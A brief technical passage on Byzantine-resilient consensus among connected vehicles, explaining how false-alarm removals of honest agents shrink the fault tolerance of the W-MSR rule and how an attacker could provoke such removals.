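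Mistaken removals can also weaken the group's other defences. Among 20 fully connected agents, the W-MSR rule tolerates up to six Byzantine members. If false alarms remove three honest agents, the remaining 17 can tolerate only five. An attacker might cause such removals on purpose, for example by driving in a way that makes honest cars behave oddly until their neighbours stop trusting them.
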